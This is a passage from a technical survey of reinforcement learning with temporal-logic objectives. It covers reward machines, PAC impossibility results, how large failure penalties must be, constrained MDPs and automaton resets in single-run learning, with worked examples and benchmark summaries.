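The second inequality is that every policy π has a counterpart π′ whose reward is at least π's probability of success. The counterpart copies π until it first reaches a pair that belongs to an ASEC of the real environment, then follows the chosen actions. The flag may be ⊥ at that point, because π may have abandoned a false plan on the way. But π′ has never been in this pair before, so its next transition is new and restores the flag. After that, π′ takes only one action in each pair, so E contains no alternative action that could rank higher on the list. Once E contains the whole plan, every step earns a reward of 1. Writing down π′ requires knowing the possible transitions, but the proof requires only that π′ exists.

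Theorem 12 follows by the same chain of inequalities as before. For every omega-regular objective, there is a limit-average reward machine under which every reward-optimal policy also maximizes the probability of success, whatever the transition probabilities. A designer can build this machine knowing only the automaton and the environment's states, actions and labels. As before, a policy with nearly the highest average reward also has nearly the highest probability of success.

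### The size of the record

With 10 environment states and 3 automaton states, the product has 30 pairs. If there are 2 actions and each can lead to any of the 10 environment states, up to 30 × 2 × 10 = 600 product transitions can occur. The automaton's next state adds no more transitions, because the label determines it. E can be any subset of these transitions, so there are up to 2⁶⁰⁰ records, or about 4 × 10¹⁸⁰. Even if each action had only two possible outcomes, there would be 120 transitions and up to about 10³⁶ records.

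The current record is easy to store in 600 bits, and a run can change it at most 600 times. Learning is harder because the optimality guarantee applies to policies that can depend on the whole machine state, and a table-based learner keeps separate estimates for each machine state. What it learns about an action under one record does not carry over to a record that differs by a single irrelevant transition.

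Le and colleagues acknowledge that the general machine is exponentially large, and they conjecture that no general machine can be much smaller. If the designer knows which transitions are possible, the simpler machine with a permanent ⊥ is enough. In this example it has 4 states, one for each automaton state and one for ⊥. But if the designer overlooks a possible transition, the list can include a false plan, which the simpler machine cannot correct.

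### What finite data cannot show

The theorem concerns infinite runs, in which every possible outcome of a repeated action eventually occurs. In a finite run, a rare outcome may not occur. Suppose "stay" in room A fails once in a million steps instead of once in a hundred. The probability of seeing no failure in 100,000 trials is (1 − 10⁻⁶)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%. The robot would need about 3 million trials to have a 95% chance of seeing one. Until it sees a failure, it earns 1 at almost every step, just as it would in room B. Yet a robot that always returns to room A has a success probability of 0, because it will roll out infinitely often.

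Alur and colleagues prove by contradiction that no algorithm has a PAC guarantee for safety. They compare two environments with two actions each. In one, the first action is always safe, and the second leads to a state where the agent fails with probability δ at each step. In the other, the first action carries this risk, and the second leads to permanent safety. No policy is close to optimal in both environments.

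Suppose an algorithm guarantees that, with probability at least 0.9, it will output at most 1,000 bad policies in any environment of this size. At least 1,001 of its first 2,001 policies must be bad in one of the two environments. If δ is 0.00005, there is a 90% chance that the first 2,001 samples include no disaster, and without a disaster the two environments produce the same data. To keep its guarantee in both environments, the algorithm would have to produce policies from that same data so that, for each environment, at most 1,000 of these policies are bad with probability at least 0.8. These two outcomes can't happen together, so their probabilities can't add up to 1.6. The same argument works for any number in place of 1,000 if δ is small enough.

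A more accurate model does not necessarily help either, because small changes in the transition probabilities can greatly change the probability of staying safe. In another example from Alur and colleagues, two transition probabilities equal 1. If a learner estimates both as 1 − δ, for any δ > 0, the best policy in its model has no chance of staying safe in the real environment, although another policy is certain to stay safe there.

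In concurrent work, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) showed in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that an LTL formula allows a PAC guarantee if and only if it is finitary, meaning that some fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether a run satisfies it. "Reach the goal within 100 steps" is finitary. F goal, G ¬hazard, ¬hazard U goal and G F checkpoint are not, because each can remain undecided for any number of steps.

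Their proof begins with an agent in a state g. One action leads to a good state with probability p, the other leads to a bad state with probability p, and otherwise the agent stays in g. The agent does not know which action is which. If its task is to reach the good state, the right action succeeds with probability 1 and the wrong one with probability 0. Until the agent has seen a transition out of g, it can only guess. To choose correctly with probability at least 1 − δ in both versions of the environment, it needs at least

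log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

samples. For δ = 0.1, this is 16 samples if p is 0.1, about 1,600 if p is 0.001 and 1.6 million if p is one in a million. Since the agent does not know p, no number of samples chosen in advance is enough. The bound applies even if the agent can sample any action in any state at will, without having to travel there first.

Yang and colleagues extend this to every formula that is not finitary. Each such formula has an endless run that repeats a finite pattern, and the outcome can still reverse after any number of repetitions. For G ¬hazard, a hazard can follow any number of safe steps, and for F goal, the goal can follow any number of steps that don't reach it. Yang and colleagues put the repeating labels on the waiting states and suitable labels on the two exits, which turns the formula into the same choice between a right and a wrong action.

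Algorithms from three research groups, including that of Hahn and colleagues, were also tested on the environment with state g. As p was lowered from 0.1 to 0.001, the algorithms needed more samples to have a 90% chance of finding a policy within 0.1 of the optimum. The pattern was similar in a second environment. An engineer who does not know p therefore cannot tell how much training is enough.

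### Guarantees that use extra knowledge

Finite-time guarantees become possible if the engineer can rule out very rare transitions. For example, if every possible transition has a probability of at least 0.01, the chance of missing a particular one in 1,000 trials is about 1 in 23,000. A learner that hasn't seen a transition after that many trials therefore has strong evidence that it is impossible. Both Alur and colleagues and Yang and colleagues cite algorithms whose guarantees depend on a known lower limit on transition probabilities.

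*Probably Approximately Correct MDP Learning and Control With Temporal Logic Constraints* (Fu and Topcu, 2014) gives an earlier guarantee. The learner estimates the transition probabilities and counts a state as known after enough visits. It merges all unknown states into one and plans within the known part of the environment for a fixed number of steps, T. Under the resulting policy, the agent either has a high chance of reaching an accepting end component or is likely to enter an unknown state and learn about it. With probability 1 − δ, the final policy's chance of success within T steps is close to the best possible chance of ever succeeding. The number of samples grows polynomially with the sizes of the environment and automaton, T, 1/ε and 1/δ, where ε is the permitted error.

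This result depends on the learned model having exactly the same possible transitions as the environment. Fu and Topcu state that the learner must have identified these transitions once all states are known. But an agent may visit a state many times without ever observing a rare transition out of it. Alur and colleagues therefore describe the result as assuming that the possible transitions are known in advance.

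Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023), in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*, replace this assumption with a single number, the ε-recurrence time T. Under any fixed memoryless policy, a run eventually settles in a set of states that it never leaves and keeps revisiting. T must be long enough that, under every deterministic memoryless policy on the product, a run of T steps visits every state of some such set twice with probability at least 1 − ε. If a policy relies on an action with a one-in-a-million chance of exit, T is therefore in the millions. An engineer who supplies a small T is in effect assuming that no such exit matters.

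Their algorithm, called ω-PAC, repeats four steps:

1. Build a model of the product from the observed frequencies. Treat every state-action pair with fewer than k samples as if it led to certain success.
2. Calculate the best policy for this model.
3. Follow that policy for T steps from the initial state and add the new samples.
4. Stop when every state-action pair that the agent could encounter within T steps has k samples.

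The optimism in the first step makes the agent explore. A policy that looks good because of an unknown pair is likely to visit that pair, and the agent then learns what the action does. For a suitable k, the final policy's success probability is within 6ε of the best, with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of steps on which the agent follows a policy more than 9ε from the best is at most of the order |S|³|A|T³/ε⁴, up to logarithmic factors, with probability at least 1 − 2δ.

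In a test on a small grid, the agent had to visit two cells again and again without getting stuck in a trap. The product had 12 states and 4 actions, and T was 19 for ε = 0.05. With δ = 0.1, the formula for k requires about 71 million samples of each state-action pair to guarantee a policy within 0.3 of the best. The program took about 40 minutes. Perez and colleagues never saw it return a suboptimal policy, and they suggest that k is much larger than necessary.

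The assumption about T is also harder to meet than it appears in this example. Perez and colleagues give an upper bound on T for engineers who know only the smallest transition probability. On this grid, where that probability is 0.2, the bound is about 22 billion steps, while the true value is 19. The number of samples grows with T³, so such a bound is useless in practice, and an engineer needs a much better estimate of how quickly runs settle.

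### Learning in the limit

Without extra knowledge, a learner can still eventually reach an optimal policy. Alur and colleagues had left open whether any algorithm could do this for all of LTL, and Le and colleagues gave one that solves a series of discounted problems. In round k, their Algorithm 1 calls an existing PAC algorithm for discounted rewards with a discount factor of 1 − 1/k, a permitted error of 1/k and a permitted failure probability of 1/k².

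| Round k | Discount factor | Permitted error | Permitted failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.000001 |

The rising discount factor gives more weight to long-run rewards. Suppose one policy averages 0.50 per step, while another averages 0.49 but earns an extra 50 near the start. In round k, their discounted rewards are roughly 0.50k and 0.49k + 50, so the better long-run policy has the higher value only after round 5,000. From then on, its lead grows while the permitted error shrinks, so a successful round can no longer return the worse policy. The argument works for deterministic memoryless policies because there are finitely many of them, so all the inferior ones have fallen behind after some round. It would not work for randomised policies, since in every round a policy that made the worse choice with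 a small enough probability could stay within the permitted error.

The failure probabilities have to shrink quickly enough for their sum to be finite. Here the sum is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, or about 1.64, so on average fewer than two of the infinitely many rounds fail, and with probability 1 only finitely many do. With a failure probability of 1/k, the sum would be infinite and this argument would not rule out infinitely many failures.

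Theorem 16 therefore states that, with probability 1, every policy from some round onwards has the highest limit-average reward. This applies to ordinary reward functions, and to reward machines if the learner runs on the product of the environment and the machine. Theorem 18 combines this result with the (q, f, E) machine to show that a learner can, in the limit, find optimal policies for every omega-regular objective without knowing the transition probabilities. The algorithm does not indicate when it has reached the round after which its policies stay optimal, and the impossibility results rule out any general test for this.

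An older approach does not achieve this result. In 2003, Brafman and Tennenholtz proposed an algorithm for average rewards that requires as input the time policies take to approach their long-run average. They suggested trying larger and larger guesses when this time is unknown. Le and colleagues point out that this gives policies within a fixed error of the optimum. To reach the optimum itself, the learner would have to reduce the error while increasing the guess, but the correct guess depends on the error.

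Algorithm 1 is mainly a proof that such learning is possible, and Le and colleagues report no experiments. Each round starts from scratch, although they suggest reusing earlier estimates of the transition probabilities. A discounted PAC algorithm needs more samples as the discount factor and the required accuracy increase, and both increase in every round. With the general machine, the learner also has to work on a product with up to 2⁶⁰⁰ records in the example above.

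### Average rewards without discounting

Two papers from 2026 present algorithms that maximise average rewards directly. Most earlier algorithms for this assume either that an agent can always undo a mistake or that every policy settles in a single region of the environment. Neither assumption suits reward machines for temporal logic. After its second visit to the station, the car cannot return to q₁, and a transition in E stays there for the rest of the run. An MDP is multichain if some policy can settle in more than one separate region, depending on chance or on where it starts.

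In *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs*, Yu and Heidt (2026) describe almost any real system with irrevocable decisions as a multichain problem. For instance, a robot that goes down a steep slope may be unable to climb back up. Their method first divides the environment into regions where the agent can stay and move freely, and the states between those regions. One learning algorithm then estimates the best average reward within each region, and another determines whether the agent should stay in a region for good or leave it through a particular state and action.

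In the product for the petrol station, the regions are the road before the first visit, the road after one visit, and the road and station together after a second visit. With the three-state reward machine that gives a reward of 1 for every step starting in q₁, the best average rewards in these regions are 0, 1 and 0, respectively. The car should therefore leave the first region by taking b and stay in the second by always taking a.

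Yu and Heidt proved that, with probability 1, the estimates converge to the best average reward and the policies are optimal after some finite time. Their learner does not need to estimate transition probabilities or solve discounted problems. It does need the set of possible transitions, because the division into regions depends on it. An engineer who knows this set can also use the small reward machine with a permanent ⊥, so the two methods can be combined without the exponential record. Yu and Heidt suggest that a learner could discover the transitions by exploring, but leave this to future work. Rare transitions would again be a problem for such a learner.

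In *Policy Gradient Algorithms in Average-Reward Multichain MDPs*, Lee and Ryu (2026) study methods that improve a policy by making small adjustments to its action probabilities. They derive a formula for the effect of each adjustment. Adjustments in states that the agent keeps revisiting change how much reward it receives there, while adjustments in states that it eventually leaves for good change where it ends up. Their algorithm does not require knowledge of the possible transitions, but it considers only positive policies, which give every action a probability above zero in every state. Its guarantee compares the result only with the best positive policies.

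For tasks that require commitment, this guarantee can be empty. At the petrol station, a positive policy takes b with some probability at every step on the road, so with probability 1 the car eventually makes a second visit. Every positive policy therefore has an average reward of 0, which makes them all equally good by this standard. Reducing the probability of b from 1% to 0.001% only postpones the second visit, and the average jumps from 0 to 1 when that probability is exactly 0. Lee and Ryu note that the average reward can be discontinuous at the boundary of the positive policies, and the successful policy for the petrol station lies on that boundary.

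## How large must the penalty for a failure state be?

A reward machine that gives zero reward after a failure deters the agent from failing only if continuing has a positive expected return. Designers often penalize the agent by 1 for every step to make it hurry, and end the run when it fails. Failure then stops the penalties, so an agent that is far from its goal gets the highest return by failing as soon as it can.

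Without a penalty, the medicine robot would learn to break the rule. Its shortest successful trip takes 6 steps, at a cost of 6. If it carries the medicine back into the wet corridor, it breaks the rule at step 3 and the run ends at a cost of 3. A violation penalty of more than 3 fixes the problem. If the dry corridor were 50 squares long instead of two, the successful trip would take 54 steps and the penalty would have to exceed 51. The hazard is the same in both cases, so a designer can't choose the penalty from the hazard alone.

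Positive rewards can also discourage failure. Some simulated walking robots earn an "alive bonus" at every time step until they fall, so they lose all later bonuses by falling. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) removed this bonus from its test tasks because the bonus already encodes part of the safety objective.

### States that are doomed before they fail

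A penalty also has to outweigh whatever reward the agent can collect between its mistake and the failure. In an irrecoverable state, a violation has not happened yet but is unavoidable. Thomas and colleagues give the example of a car that is too fast and too close to a pedestrian to stop. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, describe the complementary set, the "viability kernel", which contains the states from which the agent can avoid failure for ever.

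Irrecoverable states can also arise in the product MDP, as with the medicine robot behind the locked door, and a deadline can create them. In Seaquest, suppose the submarine must surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver and rises one level per step. If it is 20 levels down with 15 steps left, it will miss the deadline, but the automaton keeps counting until the deadline passes, and the submarine can keep collecting rewards until then. Whether the state is irrecoverable depends on both the depth and the steps left, since a depth of 20 is fine with 25 steps left, and 15 steps are enough from a depth of 10.

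### A bound for deterministic environments

Thomas and colleagues calculate a sufficient penalty for deterministic environments. Once the agent enters a violation state, it stays there and receives a reward of −C at every step. All other rewards lie between r_min and r_max. An action is unsafe if it leads to a violation or to an irrecoverable state. They assume that a violation follows within H steps of any unsafe action, counting the action itself.

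At best, an unsafe action earns r_max for H steps and then −C for ever, which is worth

[r_max(1 − γᴴ) − Cγᴴ] / (1 − γ).

A safe action leaves the agent able to avoid violations for ever. At worst it earns r_min at every step, which is worth r_min/(1 − γ). The safe action is therefore always better if

C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max.

With such a C, an optimal policy never takes an unsafe action in a state where a safe one exists. For rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the bound gives:

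| Steps to violation, H | C must exceed | The same penalty as a single payment |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | 11 |
| 30 | 0.35 | 35 |
| 100 | 1.73 | 173 |
| 1,000 | about 23,000 | about 2.3 million |

The last column matters when the designer ends the run at the violation, because the whole penalty, C/(1 − γ), must then be applied at once. With γ = 0.99, applying only C would make the penalty 100 times too small. The published lemma also contains a small error, because it counts H from the irrecoverable state instead of from the action that leads there. Adding 1 to H corrects this, which raises the bound from 0.11 to 0.12 for H = 10.

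The formula also explains the two opening cases. If every step gives a reward of −1 forever, r_min and r_max are both −1 and C must exceed 1 for every H, so an agent that has failed must lose more per step than one that has not. Ending the run without a penalty is equivalent to setting C = 0, which is too small in this case. If every step gives a reward between 1 and 2 and H is 10, the bound is about −0.89, so C = 0 is large enough and ending the run is a sufficient deterrent.

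An engineer still has to know H. A braking car's stopping time gives an estimate, and H can be as long as the deadline for a rule that has one. Massiani and colleagues proved that in deterministic environments, under mild assumptions, some finite penalty is sufficient and any larger one leaves the optimal safe policy unchanged. They add that the smallest sufficient penalty is often impossible to compute.

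Learners handle an enormous penalty badly, even though that result seems to favour one. Massiani and colleagues warn of poor exploration and numerical problems. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) describes a grid in which an agent receives a penalty for entering water. After bad early experiences, the agent gave low values to all states, including safe ones, and became too cautious to do the task well. When the researchers added each state's distance from danger to the input, the agent learned which states were risky and converged to an optimal policy.

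### What chance changes

In a random environment, every available action may carry some risk, and a larger penalty can then push the agent towards the riskier one. Suppose action A leads to a violation at the next step with probability 0.1, while action B leads to one after 100 steps with probability 0.15. Neither carries any other risk, and all other rewards are equal. A is safer, but with γ = 0.99 and a single penalty of 1, the expected discounted penalty is about 0.099 under A (0.1 × 0.99) and 0.055 under B (0.15 × 0.99¹⁰⁰). The agent prefers B whatever the size of the penalty, and its preference gets stronger as the penalty grows. The eventual discounting that Goodall and Belardinelli use avoids this error because it doesn't discount the time before a violation.

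Thomas and colleagues sketch an extension to random environments in an appendix. They call an action p-irrecoverable if it leads to a violation with probability at least p even when the agent does its best afterwards, and they assume that such an action causes a violation within H steps with probability at least q. Their derivation requires qγᴴ to be greater than p, but they also state that q is at most p, so no penalty C meets their condition for rewards between 0 and 1. The argument can work only if every action above the risk threshold is much more dangerous than the threshold itself. They leave experiments on random environments to future work.

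Randomness in the policy causes a separate problem. Many current algorithms, including the soft actor-critic algorithm that Thomas and colleagues built on, give the agent a bonus for unpredictable choices. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Future Actions*, point out that the optimal policy then gives every action some probability, so no finite penalty makes it perfectly safe. They proved that if the penalty exceeds a finite threshold, the most likely action in each state is safe, and an engineer can deploy the policy that always takes it. The threshold depends on the weight of the bonus. If the agent is penalized only on reaching a failure state, the threshold also grows exponentially with the longest time the agent can spend in irrecoverable states.

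Penalizing the agent earlier allows a smaller penalty. If an engineer could penalize entry into any irrecoverable state, H would be 1 in the deterministic bound, and C would need to exceed only about 0.01. This requires knowing which states are irrecoverable, which the learner usually has to discover.

In one experiment, a pendulum received more reward the closer it leaned to 40°, an angle from which its motor was too weak to bring it back. Passing 90° was a failure and carried a penalty of 90. The trained agents leaned towards 40° but stayed where they could recover. With a larger bonus for unpredictability, they stayed closer to upright and withstood stronger disturbances. The same setting made a hopping robot slower, and sometimes the robot learned to stand still.

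### The Minmax penalty

Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, sought the smallest penalty that makes the best policy as safe as possible whatever the task rewards. They allow chance but not discounting, and every run ends either at a safe goal or in an unsafe state. Their formula uses two properties of the environment:

- The diameter D is the largest expected number of steps before a run ends, over all starting states and all policies that are certain to end it.
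- The controllability, written κ here, measures how much the choice of policy affects safety. For each pair of policies, take the state where their probabilities of ending safely differ most. κ is the smallest such difference over all pairs. It has to leave out pairs that are equally safe, or it would be zero in most environments.

If the task rewards lie between R_min and R_max, the Minmax penalty is the larger of −R_min and

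(R_max − R_min) × D/κ.

The second term comes from comparing a risky policy with the safest one. If the range of rewards includes 0, the risky policy can gain at most (R_max − R_min)D in other rewards. In some state, it is also at least κ more likely to incur the penalty, so a penalty above the formula's value always outweighs the gain.

Their example is a chain of four states. From the start, action a₁ leads to a middle state with probability 1 − p and to an unsafe state with probability p. Action a₂ swaps these probabilities. In the middle state, either action reaches the goal with probability 1 − p and otherwise leaves the agent there. Each step costs 1, except that entering the unsafe state costs the penalty x.

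For p = 0, a₁ reaches the goal in two steps at a cost of 2, and a₂ ends the run at once at a cost of x. The penalty must exceed 2, as the formula gives. For any p below 0.5, a₁ is the safer action. The route through the middle state costs 1 + 1/(1 − p) on average, so a₁ is the better choice exactly when x is above that amount. The formula has D = 2 and κ = 1 − 2p, and it asks for much more:

| p | Penalty that is actually needed | Minmax penalty |
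|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.0 |
| 0.1 | 2.11 | 2.5 |
| 0.25 | 2.33 | 4.0 |
| 0.4 | 2.67 | 10.0 |

This contradicts part (ii) of Theorem 1, the paper's main theorem. Part (i) states that any penalty above the Minmax value makes the optimal policy safe. Part (ii) states that, for all task rewards, any smaller penalty makes it unsafe. But with p = 0.25, the optimal policy is already safe at a penalty of 3, which is below the Minmax value of 4.

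Part (ii) also fails without randomness. If p = 0 and the reward for reaching the goal is 10, then action a₁ is worth 9 and, without a penalty, a₂ is worth 0. The best policy is therefore safe even with no penalty, but the formula gives a penalty of 22. The Minmax penalty is sufficient but can be far larger than necessary.

The research group has since changed its theory. The 2024 poster for *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues) gives only a lower and an upper bound for the smallest safe penalty and states that estimating it accurately is NP-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. The abstract of the latest version, *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026), no longer claims an exact bound and presents the penalty as a simple learning rule.

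That rule needs neither D nor κ. The learner records the lowest and highest state values it has estimated and uses the difference as the penalty. In effect, this replaces (R_max − R_min)D with an estimate and sets κ to 1. Nangue Tasse and colleagues justify that choice of κ for deterministic environments with reachable safe goals. In stochastic environments, they rely on failures to correct the penalty, since each failure lowers some value estimates and so raises it. In the 2023 algorithm the penalty can rise but never fall, so one estimate that is far too high or too low early in training could permanently inflate it.

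### What the experiments found

Thomas and colleagues tested their penalty on four simulated robots, with 5 runs per algorithm. Three of the robots failed by falling over, and the fourth, a version of HalfCheetah, by touching the ground with its head. Their learner builds a model of the environment and simulates 10 steps ahead from states it has visited, so it can predict some falls. It matched or beat the rewards of several safe learning methods that had no model, with far fewer violations.

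Part of that advantage may come from the model, so the same learner with C = 0 is a fairer comparison. It learned about as efficiently but had more violations, so the penalty did help. Larger fixed values of C reduced violations further but slowed the growth in reward. The theory assumes the learner uses the worst of the model's predictions, but the tested version used their average because the worst case made the learner too cautious.

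In the 2023 Minmax experiments, Nangue Tasse and colleagues first tested a learned penalty in a small grid with lava, where a quarter of the agent's moves were replaced at random. Over 70 runs, small fixed penalties produced unsafe policies and large ones slowed learning, while the learned penalty struck a reasonable balance between safety and learning speed. They then trained a simulated robot in Safety Gym to reach goals without touching hazards. Any collision ended the episode with a reward of −1, which their method replaced with the learned penalty. Over 10 runs, their method had far fewer collisions than an ordinary learner and two constraint-based learners, but it also earned less reward.

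Later researchers have reused the horizon bound more than they have tested it. Honari, Ghafarian Tamizi and Najjaran (2024), in *Safety Optimized Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, combine it with a network that estimates the risk of failure, and reduce positive rewards as that risk rises. They report considerably fewer violations than six other methods across seven robot tasks, with higher or competitive rewards. Users of their method don't have to set a limit on risk, but they do have to set how aggressive the agent should be. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) applies the same argument to learning from a fixed set of recorded data. Hand-picked penalties remain common as a baseline. In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the comparison learners receive a penalty of either 1 or 1,000 for each violation.

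### Penalties and cost constraints

A designer who can't settle on a penalty can instead limit the expected cost of failures, as in a constrained MDP. Many algorithms for this still use a penalty internally, but they adjust it during training, raising it when the cost is above the limit and lowering it when the cost is below.

A fixed penalty and a limit on average failures can lead to different behaviour. Suppose a fast route earns 10 and fails one time in five, while a slow route earns 6 and never fails. With a penalty below 20, the agent always takes the fast route, and with a penalty above 20 it always takes the slow one. Now suppose the designer instead allows 0.05 failures per run on average. The best policy takes the fast route a quarter of the time and earns 7 on average. No fixed penalty makes this mixture the only best policy, since at exactly 20 every mixture is equally good.

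A limit of 0.05 on the probability of failure is easier to explain to a safety engineer than a penalty of 20, but it may be impossible to meet. If every route fails at least one time in ten, no policy can meet the limit, whereas a penalty still favors the safer routes. A limit on the average also allows a few very bad runs. Honari and colleagues add that a badly tuned limit can lead to a poor policy.

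Neither penalties nor constraints guarantee safety during training. The bounds on penalties describe the policy that an agent would follow after learning, and a learner without a model has to enter a failure state before it receives the penalty. In the lava grid, the agent explored by choosing one of four actions at random 10% of the time. When it was next to a lava square, this exploration alone gave it a 2.5% chance per step of entering that square, whatever the penalty. According to *A Provable Approach for End-to-End* (2025), constrained learners that gather their own experience usually have no guarantee of meeting the constraints while they learn, and may take many unsafe actions before they converge.

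Yang, Teh and colleagues (2026) found in *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration* that as a policy gets safer, it produces fewer examples of violations. The learner then has less data for estimating which states it can still recover from, and the resulting errors can make the policy less safe again. *Safe-Support Q-Learning* (2026) instead confines learning, as far as possible, to a set of states that the designer already knows to be safe.

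## When should a learner reset after a failure?

Most methods so far assume that training consists of many separate runs. After a failure, or after a fixed number of steps, the simulator returns the environment to s₀ and the automaton to q₀, and the agent tries again. Resetting the automaton is always possible, because it changes only the learner's bookkeeping. Resetting the environment is easy in a simulator, but in the real world somebody may have to pick up a fallen robot and carry it back to the start.

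The two resets repair different failures. If a robot with the task F G bay jumps too early and then rolls out of the bay, its automaton is stuck in the trap but the robot itself is fine, so an automaton reset is enough. The medicine robot behind the locked door, however, needs somebody to open the door. Resetting its automaton would only make the automaton's state wrong, since that state would indicate that the robot was empty-handed when it was still carrying the medicine.

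### How one wrong guess can end all learning

Kazemi and colleagues study an agent that learns in a single endless run, with no environment resets at all. They use Differential Q-learning, an existing algorithm for average rewards. After a step from s to s′ with action a and reward r, it calculates the error

δ = r − r̄ + max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

where r̄ is its current estimate of the best average reward. It then moves both Q(s, a) and r̄ by a small multiple of δ. No discount factor is involved.

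The convergence guarantee for this algorithm requires a communicating MDP, in which the agent can get from any state to any other under some policy. An agent with only one run needs this property because if it enters a region it cannot leave, it can't go back to try alternatives and learns nothing more about the rest of the environment.

Even when the environment is communicating, its product with an automaton may not be. For example, a robot can enter and leave its charging bay repeatedly, but the automaton for F G bay cannot leave its trap state. An agent that explores at random will soon reach the trap and receive 0 reward on every later step. Another example in the paper is the task (F G a) ∨ (F G ¬a), whose automaton has one accepting state for each alternative and no path between them.

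### A reset that costs something

The solution is to give the agent an extra action that returns the automaton to q₀ and leaves the environment unchanged. Resetting earns a negative reward c, accepting transitions earn 1, and all other steps earn 0.

The extra action makes the product communicating again. To get from (s, q) to any other pair (s′, q′), the agent first travels to s₀ in the environment, regardless of how the automaton's state changes along the way. It then resets the automaton, which puts the product in (s₀, q₀). From there it can reach (s′, q′), since the product contains only pairs reachable from (s₀, q₀).

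If resets are too cheap, however, the agent can profit from failing repeatedly. Suppose the robot must either stay in the bay for good from some point on or visit the ward again and again. A round trip to the ward takes 10 steps and includes one accepting transition, so a robot that does rounds forever completes the task and averages 0.1. The bay slopes slightly, and the robot rolls out with probability 0.01 at each step, so it can never stay for good. But it can commit to staying, earn 1 per step for 99 steps on average, roll out, reset the automaton, drive back in and commit again. This cycle takes 103 steps on average, and its average reward is

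(99 + c)/103.

With c = −1, this is about 0.95, so the learner prefers the bay to the rounds and fails the task with probability 1. The rounds are better only when c is below about −89. If the robot rolled out once in 1,000 steps instead, c would have to be below about −899.

Lemma 4.4 in the paper gives a general threshold. Let p be the long-run fraction of steps on which a policy resets the automaton. The other steps earn at most 1 each, so the policy's average reward is at most

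pc + (1 − p).

Let p_min be the lowest value of p among all memoryless policies on the product that keep resetting forever. If c is below −1/p_min, then pc is below −1 for each of these policies, so their averages are all negative. A policy that stops resetting averages at least 0, so the best memoryless policy resets only finitely often. In the example, the robot in the bay resets on 1 step in 103, so c has to be below −103, or lower still if some other policy resets more rarely.

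The lemma also has to rule out the earlier problem with rewarding accepting transitions, where an agent chose a risky route because it produced them more often. That example relied on a dead end, but in a communicating product an agent can always get from a state with low reward to a better one. Under an optimal policy, every possible outcome therefore has the same average reward. If this average is positive, the agent keeps taking accepting transitions with probability 1. If it is 0, no policy can satisfy the task at all.

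Like the threshold for ζ in the sink construction, p_min depends on the unknown transition probabilities, so the convergence theorem guarantees only that a suitable c exists.

### "Eventually always", worked through

Kazemi and colleagues add a second kind of reset to speed up learning. From some automaton states, such as the trap, no sequence of labels leads to an accepting transition. Whenever the automaton would enter such a state, a hard reset sends it to q₀ instead and penalizes the agent by c. The agent spends no time in the trap and doesn't have to discover the reset action there. Hard resets never turn a failing run into a successful one or a successful run into a failing one, and the lemma still holds.

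For F G bay, take an environment with just two states, inside and outside the bay, and suppose the robot can move between them or stay put as it likes. Jumping takes one step. The table compares four ways to behave:

| Behaviour | Average reward | Satisfies F G bay? |
|---|---|---|
| Jump inside the bay, then stay there | 1 | Yes |
| Stay in the bay without ever jumping | 0 | Yes |
| Jump, stay for k steps, leave, return, and repeat | (k + c)/(k + 3) | No |
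| The same, but with k = 1, then 2, then 3, and so on | 1 | No |

In the third row, each cycle includes one hard reset, on the step where the robot leaves the bay. Staying in the bay already earns the most a step can earn, and the row's average is below 1 for every k and every negative c, so any negative c is enough for this task.

The fourth row is an exception that Kazemi and colleagues point out. After n cycles, the robot has been reset n times but has spent about n²/2 steps in the bay. The average penalty per step therefore approaches zero for any c, and the average reward approaches 1, even though the robot leaves the bay infinitely often. As in the earlier example with an outside reward, these ever longer stays require unlimited memory. The lemma covers only policies that are memoryless on the product, the kind Differential Q-learning produces. The theorem by Le and colleagues, by contrast,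 applies to every policy with the highest average reward.

### Which tasks can forget their past

Only the labels after the last reset determine whether the automaton accepts a run. Ignoring the earlier labels does no harm if adding a finite prefix to a satisfying run always produces another satisfying run. Tasks with this property are called absolute liveness properties. An LTL formula φ expresses one if φ is satisfiable and equivalent to F φ.

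F goal, G F checkpoint and G F bay all qualify. The petrol station task does not, because it allows exactly one visit. After two visits, a car could reset the automaton, visit the station a third time and then stay on the road, and the automaton would accept. G ¬hazard and ¬hazard U goal do not qualify either, since a hazard at the beginning violates them whatever happens afterwards. Some ordinary liveness properties also fail to qualify. For example, a run that starts with a and never produces b satisfies "the first step has label a, or b happens eventually", but adding a first step without a makes it violate the property.

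Kazemi and colleagues suggest that a designer can replace any specification φ with F φ, which always has the required property if φ is satisfiable. This is often reasonable for tasks, but it completely changes the meaning of safety rules. For example, "never crash" is G ¬crash, while F G ¬crash means "eventually stop crashing". A car that crashes a thousand times and then drives safely forever satisfies F G ¬crash without penalty.

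An engineer should therefore reset only the automaton that tracks task progress, and record safety violations separately, where no reset can erase them. For the medicine robot, this means choosing the design with two automata. The general reward machine of Le and colleagues follows the same principle, since a new transition restores only the machine's deviation flag.

In a single endless run, the first crash permanently breaks the rule "never crash", so the learner needs another measure to keep improving, such as the number of crashes. Separate runs avoid this problem because each one is a new trial of the same rule. But if the robot is real, a new run doesn't undo earlier crashes, so the record should include every crash during training.

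### The benchmarks

Kazemi and colleagues tested their method, with hard resets, on ten small environments of 4 to 2,592 states. All ten were communicating and had absolute liveness tasks. They compared their method with Hahn and colleagues' sink construction and Bozkurt and colleagues' scheme with two discount factors, both using ordinary Q-learning.

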